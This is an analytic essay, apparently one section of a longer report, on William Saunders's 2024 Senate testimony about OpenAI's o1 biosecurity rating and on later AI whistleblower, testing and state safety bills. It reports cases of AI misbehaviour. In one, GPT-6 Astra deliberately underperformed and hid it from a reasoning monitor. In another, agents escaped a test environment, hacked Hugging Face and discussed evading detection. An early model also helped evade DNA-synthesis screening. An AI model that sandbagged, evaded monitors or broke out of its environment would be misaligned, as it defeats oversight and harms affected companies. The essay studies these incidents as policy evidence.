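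This weakens OpenAI's argument about o1 that novices would be held back by "hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace". In this task, many people went wrong before their manual skill mattered. But it is impossible to know how many of them would have failed at the laboratory work anyway, and the reanalysis included no new laboratory work with a 2026 model.

Computer-based tests show much larger gains than the Active Site trial. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. This difference is a good reason not to treat written scores as a measure of what novices can do with real samples.

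The Los Alamos work has so far added little evidence. Researchers there reported a pilot study in 2025 in which employees new to laboratory work tried to make bacteria produce a particular peptide, using either a reasoning model or the internet alone. Hong and colleagues group it with studies that were very small, short or both. The pilot also differs from the experiment OpenAI announced in July 2024, which was to measure how much GPT-4o helped. OpenAI cited no laboratory results among its reasons for treating ChatGPT agent as High.

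### Expert help as a step towards greater risk

Saunders had presented o1's help to experts as a step towards biological weapons risk. The ratings fit that claim well. OpenAI raised its rating from Medium to "on the cusp" of High in about five months and to High within ten.

The ratings are not independent proof, however. The first High rating was a precaution, and fourteen months later OpenAI still described GPT-6 Astra's High rating as one. The Active Site trial found that models more advanced than o1 gave novices at most modest help. The models' knowledge has clearly grown, but it is still uncertain how much that growth helps an untrained person in a laboratory, especially with the models of 2026, which no comparable trial has tested.

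Expert help may also have deserved more attention in its own right. OpenAI and outside specialists identified two main ways ChatGPT agent might be misused. One was to help novices, which is the definition of High. The other was "directly uplifting experts to create, modify, and deploy known biological threats". OpenAI called this an additional concern and was building safeguards against it three months after dropping the level that covered it. OpenAI had called the risk from expert help limited in both o1 cards, but the specialists apparently did not think that was reason enough to ignore it.

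### Testing practice after o1

Saunders also warned that without rigorous testing, developers might miss a dangerous capability. In several cases since then, testers had too little time or tested something other than the final product.

OpenAI ran its biological tests of the full o1 on a near-final version, then released a later one. It said the later changes mainly improved how the model followed instructions and formatted its answers, and judged that the earlier results still applied. That was plausible, since the underlying model was the same. But o1-preview had gained about eight points on ProtocolQA between its near-final and final versions, so late changes can affect biological scores. In the passage on the scope of testing in the PDF issued on 5 December, OpenAI said only that exact figures might vary slightly. The web version of that passage specifies which tests used which version.

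In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to examine o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. That may be so, but faster automated tests do not replace the time outsiders need to learn how to get the best from a model. Lack of time had also been METR's difficulty with o1-preview.

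ChatGPT agent changed while SecureBio was testing it. It began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of working through long chains of searches, and its scores on two sets of questions fell below o3's. Those scores understated what the product could do. OpenAI disclosed the problem and still rated the model High.

Outside evaluators were still short of time in 2026. In an evaluation unrelated to biology, Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, examined how easily people could monitor GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. According to OpenAI, the institute could not finish testing the model as an agent and said that limited time had made its analysis less thorough.

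The tests of GPT-6.2 Astra went better. SecureBio received access on 26 October 2026, three weeks before the release, and reported its first findings four days later. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early version refused only 2.1 per cent of requests to help evade the safety checks that DNA suppliers use. Previous models had refused them all. OpenAI supplied a corrected version, which refused every request, and SecureBio delivered its final report four days before the release. Every version with the full safeguards blocked the requests, so customers would have had some protection even without the correction.

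These cases show that the conditions Saunders worried about continued after he left OpenAI. The GPT-6.2 case also supports his request for outside testing before release, because SecureBio found a weakness while there was still time to fix it. None of these cases shows that OpenAI released a model with a dangerous biological ability that its tests had missed.

A newer problem is that a model could hide its abilities from testers, even if they had unlimited time. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to do badly on purpose on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberate errors. The same monitor had caught nearly all of them in GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did not report Astra deliberately failing a biological test without being told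 to, but the company concluded that it probably could not reliably catch the model hiding its abilities.

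## The testimony and later bills in Congress

In 2025, senators introduced two bills that resemble what Saunders had asked for. In May, a group led by Chuck Grassley proposed legal protection for AI whistleblowers. In September, Hawley and Blumenthal proposed making AI companies submit their most powerful models to a federal testing programme. Neither bill mentions Saunders, the hearing, o1 or biological weapons, and the sponsors gave other reasons for both.

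### What would count as influence

Evidence that a witness influenced a bill can take several forms. From strongest to weakest, they are:

1. a statement by a sponsor or a committee that the testimony was a reason for the bill
2. bill text that repeats something particular to the testimony, such as the o1 finding
3. a provision that grants a request nobody was making before the hearing
4. sponsorship by senators who took part in the hearing

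Sponsorship is weak evidence of the testimony's influence because senators hear from many people. Blumenthal's subcommittee alone held six AI hearings in that Congress. But the lack of a citation does not rule out influence, since bills seldom name the people who inspired them. Committees often explain a bill's purpose in a report when they send it to the full Senate, but neither bill had reached that stage by June 2026.

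A provision that matches one of Saunders's requests is good evidence only if the request was new. Most of his were not.

| What Saunders asked for | Who had already raised it |
|---|---|
| Protection for employees who report dangers that break no law | Saunders and the other signatories of the June 2024 open letter, who said existing law did not cover such reports |
| Third-party testing before and after release | Five senators, who asked OpenAI in July 2024 about independent testing before release |
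| An independent oversight body, mandatory transparency and shared test results | Blumenthal and Hawley, whose 2023 framework included an oversight body and transparency requirements |
| A contact point in government with the expertise to understand employees' concerns | The open letter's signatories, in part, who asked companies to set up an anonymous channel to regulators |

The contact point is the most useful of these for tracing influence. Whistleblower Network News' *Need for Whistleblower Protections in Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2024) reproduces an exchange in which Saunders told Blumenthal it was "very unclear what parts of the government may have expertise" in a given problem. Mitchell then said that ideally employees would have an agency they could call for advice. If a later bill had created such an office, the hearing would have been a plausible source, though Mitchell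 would have deserved credit along with Saunders.

### What the whistleblower bill would do

Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on 15 May 2025 with five co-sponsors: Chris Coons, Marsha Blackburn, Amy Klobuchar, Josh Hawley and Brian Schatz. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of any business, including businesses that do not develop AI.

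The bill would protect reports of two kinds of problem. An "AI security vulnerability" is a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire AI technology at or beyond the state of the art. An "AI violation" includes any breach of federal law connected with AI, as well as a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

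A worker would need a reasonable belief that the problem existed, but would not have to be right. The worker could report it to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. The bill would also protect people who testify in or help with official investigations, including those by Congress.

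If the employer retaliated, for example by firing, demoting, threatening or blacklisting the worker, enforcement would work as follows:

1. The worker complains to the Secretary of Labor, who follows procedures already used for aviation whistleblowers.
2. If the Secretary has not made a final decision within 180 days, and the worker has not delayed the case in bad faith, the worker can sue in a federal district court and ask for a jury.
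3. A worker who wins is entitled to reinstatement with full seniority, twice the back pay owed with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs.

Employers could not use a contract to make workers give up these rights or force them into arbitration first.

### Would it have helped someone like Saunders?

Saunders asked for protection that covers more than reports of suspected crimes, and the clause on dangers would provide much of it. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, called the clause the most important part of the bill. They imagined a company whose tests show that a new model can plan devastating cyberattacks, but that misrepresents the results and releases the model with weak safeguards. They doubted that existing law would protect an employee who told the government.

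The bill is still narrower than what Saunders wanted. The danger must be substantial and specific, and the employer must have failed to respond to it appropriately. Bullock and Arnold expected that reports of "highly speculative future harms" would probably not qualify, and much of Saunders's testimony was about harms from an AGI system that nobody had built.

It is also uncertain whether the bill would have covered an OpenAI employee who believed in September 2024 that o1 belonged at High. OpenAI had broken no law by rating the model Medium, but under the bill the employee could have taken the concern to Congress if they reasonably believed that the danger was specific and that OpenAI was mishandling it. The published tests would have given limited support for that belief, because they neither established that o1 could help a novice nor ruled it out. An employee with unpublished results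 might have had a stronger case.

A complaint that OpenAI had rushed its tests would have been even harder to fit into the bill. In *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, Luskin argued that the definition of a violation should also include a company's failure to follow its own safety rules, and gave the hurried testing of GPT-4o as an example. This addition would have suited Saunders's main criticism of OpenAI, which was that it put speed before rigour.

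His account of OpenAI's security matches the bill more closely than anything else in his testimony. He described weaknesses that could have let hundreds of engineers steal the company's most advanced models, which is almost exactly what the bill calls an AI security vulnerability. But he presented the problem as a fault at OpenAI and did not ask for a separate protection for people who report such faults. The sponsors did not connect the provision with him.

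The bill would create no contact point. It would protect a worker who went to "the appropriate regulatory official", but it does not identify that official, and the Labor Department would handle retaliation rather than assess the danger. An employee worried about a model's biological abilities would still have to work out whom to tell. The bill therefore omits the request that would have linked it most clearly to the hearing.

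The bill also does not mention equity, which had given OpenAI much of its power over former staff. But it would forbid discrimination in the conditions of "post-employment", which a former employee could argue covers exclusion from a share sale. Reinstatement and back pay would be little use to someone who had resigned, as Saunders had, so they would depend on compensation or whatever other remedy the Labor Department or court thought appropriate.

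### Where the whistleblower bill came from

Grassley explained the bill's background differently. His press release, *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, mentions one event from the previous year, his letter to Altman about OpenAI's employment and exit agreements. He sent that letter about six weeks before Saunders testified. In an interview that his office publicised in June 2025, he also said that AI whistleblowers had come to him and said "that things aren't right".

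Grassley did not name those whistleblowers, so Saunders could have been one of them. But a private conversation with Grassley would be separate from the public testimony, and there is no evidence that one took place. Luskin traces Grassley's involvement to a letter that OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the Securities and Exchange Commission and that Grassley's office obtained. The letter also came before the hearing.

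Coons, the leading Democratic sponsor, did not mention the hearing either. In *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), from his office, he said he had "long been concerned" that technology companies knew much more about their products' risks than regulators and researchers did. His office presented the bill as an addition to his earlier work on making online platforms share information.

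The bill's supporters usually begin their accounts with the exit agreements and the open letter. Bullock and Arnold wrote that the dispute over OpenAI's paperwork "helped convince" employees, commentators and lawmakers of the need for legislation, and that this had led to Grassley's bill. The 22 organisations that wrote in support of the bill in 2025 also pointed to the employees who had spoken out in June 2024, according to Senator Grassley's office. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) opens with Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, who had risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement.

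Saunders contributed to this history by signing the open letter. If he influenced the bill, it was more likely through the letter than through his testimony, because the bill's supporters cite the letter and it contained the central argument three months before he repeated it under oath.

Federal law has for decades protected government employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak up. Grassley's bill takes its wording from that law and would extend the test to private companies that work with AI, so its drafters did not need Saunders's testimony for the idea or the phrase.

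The only remaining evidence that Saunders's testimony influenced the bill is that Hawley, Klobuchar and Blackburn questioned witnesses at the hearing and later co-sponsored it. This evidence is weak, because none of them asked a question that Saunders answered, and whistleblowing was not among their main subjects. Blumenthal, who invited the witnesses to discuss whistleblower protection, was not an original co-sponsor. He had still not joined by June 2026, judging from the list of co-sponsors and their states in LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, a page on a legislation-tracking website. Saunders may have made the three co-sponsors more receptive to protecting whistleblowers, but nothing they said about the bill shows that he did.

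### Support and delay

The bill attracted unusually little open opposition. Bullock and Arnold found no substantial resistance from the industry in June 2025, and thought the bill as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen. They attributed this partly to the bill being easy to comply with. A company would not have to run a test, file a report or delay a product, only refrain from punishing people who made protected reports. Support for the bill evidently did not depend on favouring stricter AI rules in general. Jay Obernolte, a Republican who introduced the House version with the Democrat Ted Lieu, was also a driving force behind an attempt to stop states from regulating AI.

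Bullock and Arnold considered a possible objection, that employees might use a broad law as cover for handing trade secrets to competitors. They replied that the clause on dangers protects only reports made inside the company or to the government, so it would not cover disclosures to journalists or campaign groups. Grassley answered a related objection about free enterprise by calling the government "a referee", and said the bill was not meant to end companies' rights to confidentiality.

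That reply also shows where the bill falls short of the open letter, which asked companies to allow public criticism and not to punish staff who disclosed confidential information publicly after other channels had failed. The bill would have legally protected Saunders if he told a Senate subcommittee about a security lapse, but not if he told a newspaper.

The bill would not offer whistleblowers financial rewards. Luskin noted that Congress usually creates such rewards only when it sets standards for a whole industry, which it had not done for AI.

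The bill did not advance despite this support. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP) on the day Grassley introduced it. Grassley chaired a different committee, Judiciary, so he could not schedule a vote on the bill himself. LegisLetter recorded no further action by June 2026. By then one more senator had signed on, but only one of the HELP Committee's 23 members was a co-sponsor. BSA, a trade group for software companies, had filed eight lobbying reports that mention the bill but do not show whether it supported or opposed it.

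In June 2026, Grassley and Coons tried to pass nearly identical protections faster by offering them as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues wrote that the amendment strengthened the proposal by extending it to contractors, although the 2025 bill had already covered contractors. They thought both versions got most things right but missed some of the pressures that keep AI employees quiet.

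The amendment then stalled as well. The Senate failed by 50 votes to 46 to bring its defence bill to the floor, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. In mid-September the group expected that negotiations with the House might go ahead with only the committee's version. In that case, the whistleblower provisions could become law only if the negotiators added them. The original bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress convenes in January 2027.

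### The Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley and Blumenthal, who had led the hearing together a year earlier, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on 29 September 2025. The bill deals with the testing of AI models, one of Saunders's main subjects. It is therefore more closely connected to the hearing than Grassley's bill is.

The bill would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. Developers of any system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations would have to take part and, on request, give the department their code, training data, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and details of how they built the system. A developer that did not comply could not release the system. Violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day.

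The department would run classified tests and use jailbreaking methods at least as strong as those it expected in the real world. It would also arrange independent third-party assessments "to the extent feasible", give developers a formal report, and recommend ways to contain the risks it found. Within 360 days and every year after that, the Secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

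The bill does not make release depend on a good test result, though it sounds like a licensing system and Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes the fine as applying when a tool operates "without government clearance". A developer that joined the programme and supplied everything the department asked for could release a model that had done alarmingly well on a test of dangerous capabilities. In that respect the bill is weaker than OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework, which barred the company from releasing a model still rated High after safeguards.

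The bill also contains no scale of dangerous abilities like the one behind o1's rating. It lists "adverse AI incidents" that the tests should look for, including loss of human control, threats to critical infrastructure, deception by an AI system, and weaponisation by a foreign adversary, a foreign terrorist group or another adversary of the government. A biological attack by terrorists would count as weaponisation, but the bill does not mention biology or distinguish known threats from novel ones, or experts from novices.

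It is unclear whether the bill would have covered o1. Its threshold depends on how much computing power a developer used to train a model, not on what the model can do, and OpenAI did not publish how much it used for o1. The Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. Saunders had suggested adding requirements when a system reached a dangerous level of capability. A computing threshold is easier to check in advance, but it could miss a smaller model that gives experts or novices substantial help.

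### Old ideas from the 2023 framework

Much of the bill can be traced to the plan that Hawley and Blumenthal had drawn up a year before Saunders testified.

| Part of the 2023 framework | In the 2025 bill |
|---|---|
| Licensing for high-risk AI development | The Energy Secretary must recommend licensing requirements |
| An independent oversight body | The Secretary must suggest any changes needed to federal oversight, such as a new office or agency |
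| Transparency | Developers must give information to the department, but not to the public |
| Watermarks and disclosure of AI use | Absent |
| Liability for harm | Absent |

In 2023 the senators wanted a licensing regime and an oversight body. Their 2025 proposal was less ambitious in that it called for collecting evidence first and having the government recommend what permanent system to build. Saunders had endorsed the original oversight body at the hearing, but the idea came from the senators.

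The bill contains provisions that Blumenthal did not mention when he summarised the framework in 2024. It would have the government study whether AI could exceed human control, and develop options for preventing or managing "artificial superintelligence", including nationalisation. These provisions reflect concerns that Saunders, Toner and many others had raised, but none repeats a particular proposal from Saunders's testimony. The bill would not give employees a channel for taking concerns to the department, although an office that tests advanced models would have been a natural place for the contact point Saunders proposed.

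Blumenthal's explanation of the bill comes closest to repeating what was said at the hearing. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office, he said that AI companies had "rushed to market with products that are unsafe for the public". Saunders had told him almost the same thing about OpenAI, but so had Toner, and in July 2024 the five senators had complained about the hurried testing of GPT-4o. In their statements, Blumenthal and Hawley spoke about infrastructure, national security, civil liberties and jobs, and neither cited the hearing or any test result from o1.

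The two senators' sponsorship is also weak evidence of Saunders's influence. They had been working together on AI since at least 2023, and two months before this bill they introduced another on the use of people's data and copyrighted works to train AI. They might well have proposed federal testing even if Saunders had never testified. One can reasonably say only that he gave them an insider's support for a plan they already had.

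### Objections to federal testing

When the bill was announced, Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) noted that the White House was warning that regulation could slow innovation and hurt the United States in competition with China. Hawley presented the programme as a way to inform Congress and called it "common-sense testing and oversight".

Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a post on a blog about security legislation, raises two more specific objections. It points out that the Energy Department would get no new money for the work, and argues that compulsory disclosure backed by heavy fines would amount to regulation in practice and would turn into a more active regulatory effort. The second point is hard to dispute, since the sponsors openly wanted the programme to lead to a permanent system, but it is a fault only if one doesn't want such a system.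 The lack of funding is a problem whatever one thinks of regulation, because the department would need experts and computing power to run demanding tests.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligent AI could threaten everyone, welcomed the bill as "A Great First Step". But MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* criticised the bill for not requiring companies to tell the government about a system before training it or using it internally. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation supported the bill with fewer reservations, and its president called it "a serious attempt" at transparency and accountability.

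The Senate referred the bill to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, which had taken no recorded action on it by June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote, arguing in a letter that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough". Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that House Speaker Mike Johnson did not expect the House to act on AI before a recess lasting until after the November election. Johnson warned against smothering innovation, and President Trump dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity as a hoax.

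Like Grassley's bill, theirs will lapse in January 2027 if Congress does not pass it first.

### Other federal bills

The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act is closer in subject to Saunders's warning about o1 than either of the 2025 bills. Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran, Angus King and Maggie Hassan introduced it in December 2024, three months after the hearing. It would have established an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department (U.S. Congress, 2024). *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan “Preserving American Dominance in AI Act”* (2024), from Senator King's office, lists the sponsors' concerns as chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats.

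The first four make up the CBRN category that OpenAI had raised to Medium for o1. The bill's main idea predates that rating and Saunders's testimony, although the overlap in threats and the timing suggest a connection. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Hassan's office, traces the idea to a framework that Romney, Reed, Moran and King had published in April 2024, five months before OpenAI rated o1 and Saunders testified. Hassan's office also described the threats as coming from "future developments" in AI, whereas Saunders had warned about a model that people could already use.

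None of the five sponsors had questioned the witnesses at the hearing. King was one of the five senators who had already written to Altman in July 2024. The rating of o1 may have encouraged the group to turn its framework into a bill, but the sponsors attributed the bill to the framework.

According to AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a summary in a database of AI laws and proposals, the bill would have barred developers from deploying models the federal office found too risky. That provision went further than the Hawley-Blumenthal bill and would have let the office make the kind of decision about a biological rating that OpenAI made for itself. The senators introduced the bill with only about two weeks left in that Congress, and AGORA lists it as defunct.

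By autumn 2026, newer events had prompted many more proposals. Solender reported that several bipartisan efforts appeared within a week after current and former Anthropic and OpenAI employees publicly warned that their companies' products could threaten human existence. The warnings also revived older proposals, including a House bill to require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems. John Kennedy, who had asked the 2024 witnesses about licensing and liability, was preparing a kill-switch bill in the Senate. But Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on Kennedy's bill, Hawley's bill, or Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence.

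The response to the 2026 warnings suggests that AI company employees can affect what Congress does, at least when their warnings coincide with a visible crisis. Saunders testified five days after o1's release, when nobody had reported that it had helped anyone cause serious harm.

Hawley also took up liability, another part of the 2023 framework that the Risk Evaluation Act had left out. He held a hearing on 30 September 2026 about AI agents that act outside their instructions, and called for new regulations. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes his stance as at odds with much of his party and the White House. He and the Democrat Chris Murphy proposed making both developers and operators criminally and civilly liable for hacking by AI agents, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026).

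In early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three newer proposals. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Lead sponsors | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and limits on how fast capabilities may grow |
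| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | A licence before any advanced model's release |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Lori Trahan | Independent evaluators, but no binding federal safety standards |

These proposals come much closer than the 2025 bills to the outside testing and oversight Saunders wanted, but there is little sign that he influenced them. Four of the five lead sponsors sit in the House, and Schiff did not question witnesses at the hearing. Trahan and Warren had challenged OpenAI about its safety practices in August 2024, a month before Saunders testified.

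The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor. Hashim and colleagues considered it the strongest, but criticised its timetable because most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. All three bills would have to be reintroduced in the new Congress, which Democrats will control.

### What Blumenthal cited in 2026

Senator Blumenthal heard Saunders's warning in person. Almost two years later, on 9 September 2026, he wrote to Altman and again explained why he thought OpenAI needed outside oversight. The letter (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026) does not mention Saunders, o1 or biological weapons.

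He began with OpenAI's July disclosure that its models had hacked Hugging Face, where Mitchell was chief ethics scientist when she testified alongside Saunders. According to the letter, OpenAI's agents had set up their own message board, looked for weaknesses in other companies' systems and discussed how to avoid detection. Researchers later found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Blumenthal asked how OpenAI had failed to notice them for weeks.

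He also objected to how OpenAI had handled the investigation. Citing The New York Times, he wrote that OpenAI had given METR and Redwood, another outside research group, data from only one week of the operation. He criticised the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September because OpenAI had acknowledged that the model's reasoning would be harder for outsiders and the company's own monitors to follow. He concluded that the case showed the need for "vigorous, mandatory independent auditing and oversight" of the kind his Risk Evaluation Act would require.

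OpenAI had also rated Astra High for biological risk. Blumenthal cited evidence of hacking and evasion rather than this rating, which he could have used to revive Saunders's warning that the company was not ready for High-risk models. The incidents he cited had already affected real companies, while the biological rating was a precaution against what a model might enable someone to do.

His letter slightly overstates what his bill would do. The Energy Department's tests would be mandatory, but independent third-party assessments would happen only where feasible. The Hugging Face hack also exposed the gap that MIRI had criticised. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the hack began when a model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. The bill's ban on deployment would not have applied to a model that OpenAI was still testing internally. The department could have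 demanded information about the model, but the bill would not have required OpenAI to announce the test in advance.

Blumenthal continued to draw on accounts from inside OpenAI. He quoted an unnamed employee who told Time that "externally, this feels like a big warning shot", but that related incidents had been happening inside the company for some time. Blumenthal asked Altman for a list of those incidents by 24 September. In their letter to congressional leaders that month, he and Hawley wrote that the recent hacks had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage AI agents could do to computer systems.

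## The testimony and state AI laws in California and New York

When Saunders testified, Governor Gavin Newsom of California was deciding whether to sign SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener to prevent AI catastrophes. The bill, which the state legislature had already passed, covered many of the same dangers as the testimony. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, twelve days after the hearing. He signed a narrower law, SB 53, a year later, and New York adopted its own AI law, the RAISE Act. Saunders had campaigned for SB 1047 in August 2024, before the hearing and before OpenAI had rated o1.

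### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 was aimed at models that cost more than $100 million to train and used at least 10^26 computing operations. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a July 2025 analysis of the later bill, developers would have had to take these steps:

- before training, put cybersecurity safeguards in place and make sure they could shut the model down
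- before release, assess whether the model could cause or materially enable "critical harms", keep the results and make reasonable efforts to add safeguards
- hire an outside auditor to check that they were complying with the law

The bill would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm and set up a state board to oversee the system.

That ban would have set a legal limit where OpenAI had only its own policy, but it might not have stopped o1. A developer would have had to consider results like OpenAI's finding that o1 could help experts reproduce a known threat. Someone would still have had to decide whether the added risk was unreasonable, and the bill did not use OpenAI's risk levels. It is also unclear whether o1 was large enough for the bill to apply.

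The whistleblower section was close to what Saunders later requested in Washington. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) explained that the section would have let employees tell the state's attorney general or labor commissioner about any model capable of causing critical harm, even if the developer had broken no law.

Legislators had widened these protections after the Assembly's privacy committee recommended it in June 2024. The recommendation came shortly after Saunders and other AI company employees published their open letter and Vox reported on OpenAI's exit agreements. The timing makes it plausible that the letter helped, although the Vox report alone could have had the same effect. The Senate testimony came three months after the recommendation, so it cannot have contributed.

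### The letter from Saunders and Kokotajlo

On 21 August 2024, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener opposing SB 1047 and said it supported federal regulation. Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, the former colleague who had refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, replied the next day in an open letter to Newsom and the leaders of the legislature.

In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), Saunders and Kokotajlo called the opposition from OpenAI, their former employer, disappointing but not surprising. They argued that the public needed accurate information about dangerous systems, "not just voluntary disclosures from companies". They also listed reasons not to trust OpenAI, including the early release of GPT-4 in India, a major security breach and the firing of a colleague who had raised security concerns.

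They answered OpenAI's objections one by one:

- The federal proposals OpenAI preferred did not protect whistleblowers or stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe.
- California could not wait for Congress, which could override the state's law if it ever passed one of its own.
- Developers had little reason to leave California, because the bill would apply to anyone doing business there.
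- OpenAI had already promised to do most of what the bill required.

The third answer is convincing, because moving a head office would not have exempted a company from the law. The last answer makes the bill sound milder than it was. Companies had promised to test their models, but SB 1047 would have added compulsory audits, a ban on some releases and fines of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 per cent for a repeat offence.

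Saunders reused some of this letter in his Senate testimony. In August, he and Kokotajlo had warned of "unprecedented cyberattacks or assisting in the creation of biological weapons", and he told the senators almost the same thing about AGI. But they also wrote in the letter that "truly dangerous systems have not yet been built". They had no biological test result to cite, because OpenAI had just rated GPT-4o Low. When o1 came out three weeks later, Saunders could add a current example to his existing warning.

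### Bengio and the Medium rating

Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, used o1's rating to argue for California's SB 1047. The day before the hearing, Firstpost reported that he said the new model's risks made regulation urgent. Benzinga, citing the Financial Times, also reported his argument for the bill.

Bengio already supported SB 1047. In August he had told TIME he worried that companies racing for market share and profit would not solve the risks on their own. The rating strengthened his case because it came from a company that opposed the bill. It showed that a developer had found a growing danger, though not an emergency, through its own tests when no law required it to run them or publish the results.

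Bengio also had a complaint about o1 that was unrelated to its biological rating. In Business Insider's *AI 'godfather' says OpenAI's new model may be able to deceive* (2024), published five days after the hearing, he called for much stronger safety tests because the model was better at deceiving people.

He took the rating from what OpenAI had published, and he spoke before Saunders testified. His campaign therefore shows that the system card had some influence on the California debate, but not that the testimony did.

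### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

Newsom objected mainly to how SB 1047 selected the models it covered. Newsom (2024) wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether anyone was using it in a high-risk setting.

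Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and said the state might need to act alone if Congress did not act. But he wanted a law based on "empirical evidence and science" and on an analysis of how AI's capabilities were developing.

The o1 card was evidence of this kind, but Newsom did not mention it, Saunders, the Senate hearing or any other test result. The card supported part of his argument, because OpenAI had given o1-mini, the smaller and faster model, the same Medium rating for biological risk as o1-preview. It also weakened any suggestion that the science was too immature to provide a starting point, though the weaknesses in OpenAI's tests would have given him a reason to be careful. Newsom may have known about the rating or the testimony, but nothing in his message suggests that either affected his decision.

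### What developers must publish under SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to work out how California should regulate the most advanced models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace led the group. It published its final report in June 2025, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 to put many of the report's recommendations into law.

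The Assembly privacy committee's September 2025 analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)*, describes the nearly final bill. The main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework explaining how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests for them, reduces the risks and uses outside assessors. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

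When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can publish these in a system card, and it can redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Could the law block a release? | Yes, if the risk was unreasonable | No |
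| Independent audits | Required | Not required |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of training computation, or 30% for repeat offences | Up to $1 million |

SB 53 would probably have changed little about the o1 system card if it had been in force in September 2024. OpenAI had already published a framework, its test results and a description of its outside testers' work. The law sets no standard for the tests, so OpenAI could still have decided for itself how much help was "meaningful" and released o1 without testing it with novices.

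The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. OpenAI's claim that o1 did not enable non-experts was poorly supported, but the company could have defended it as reasonable by pointing to the difficulty of laboratory work.

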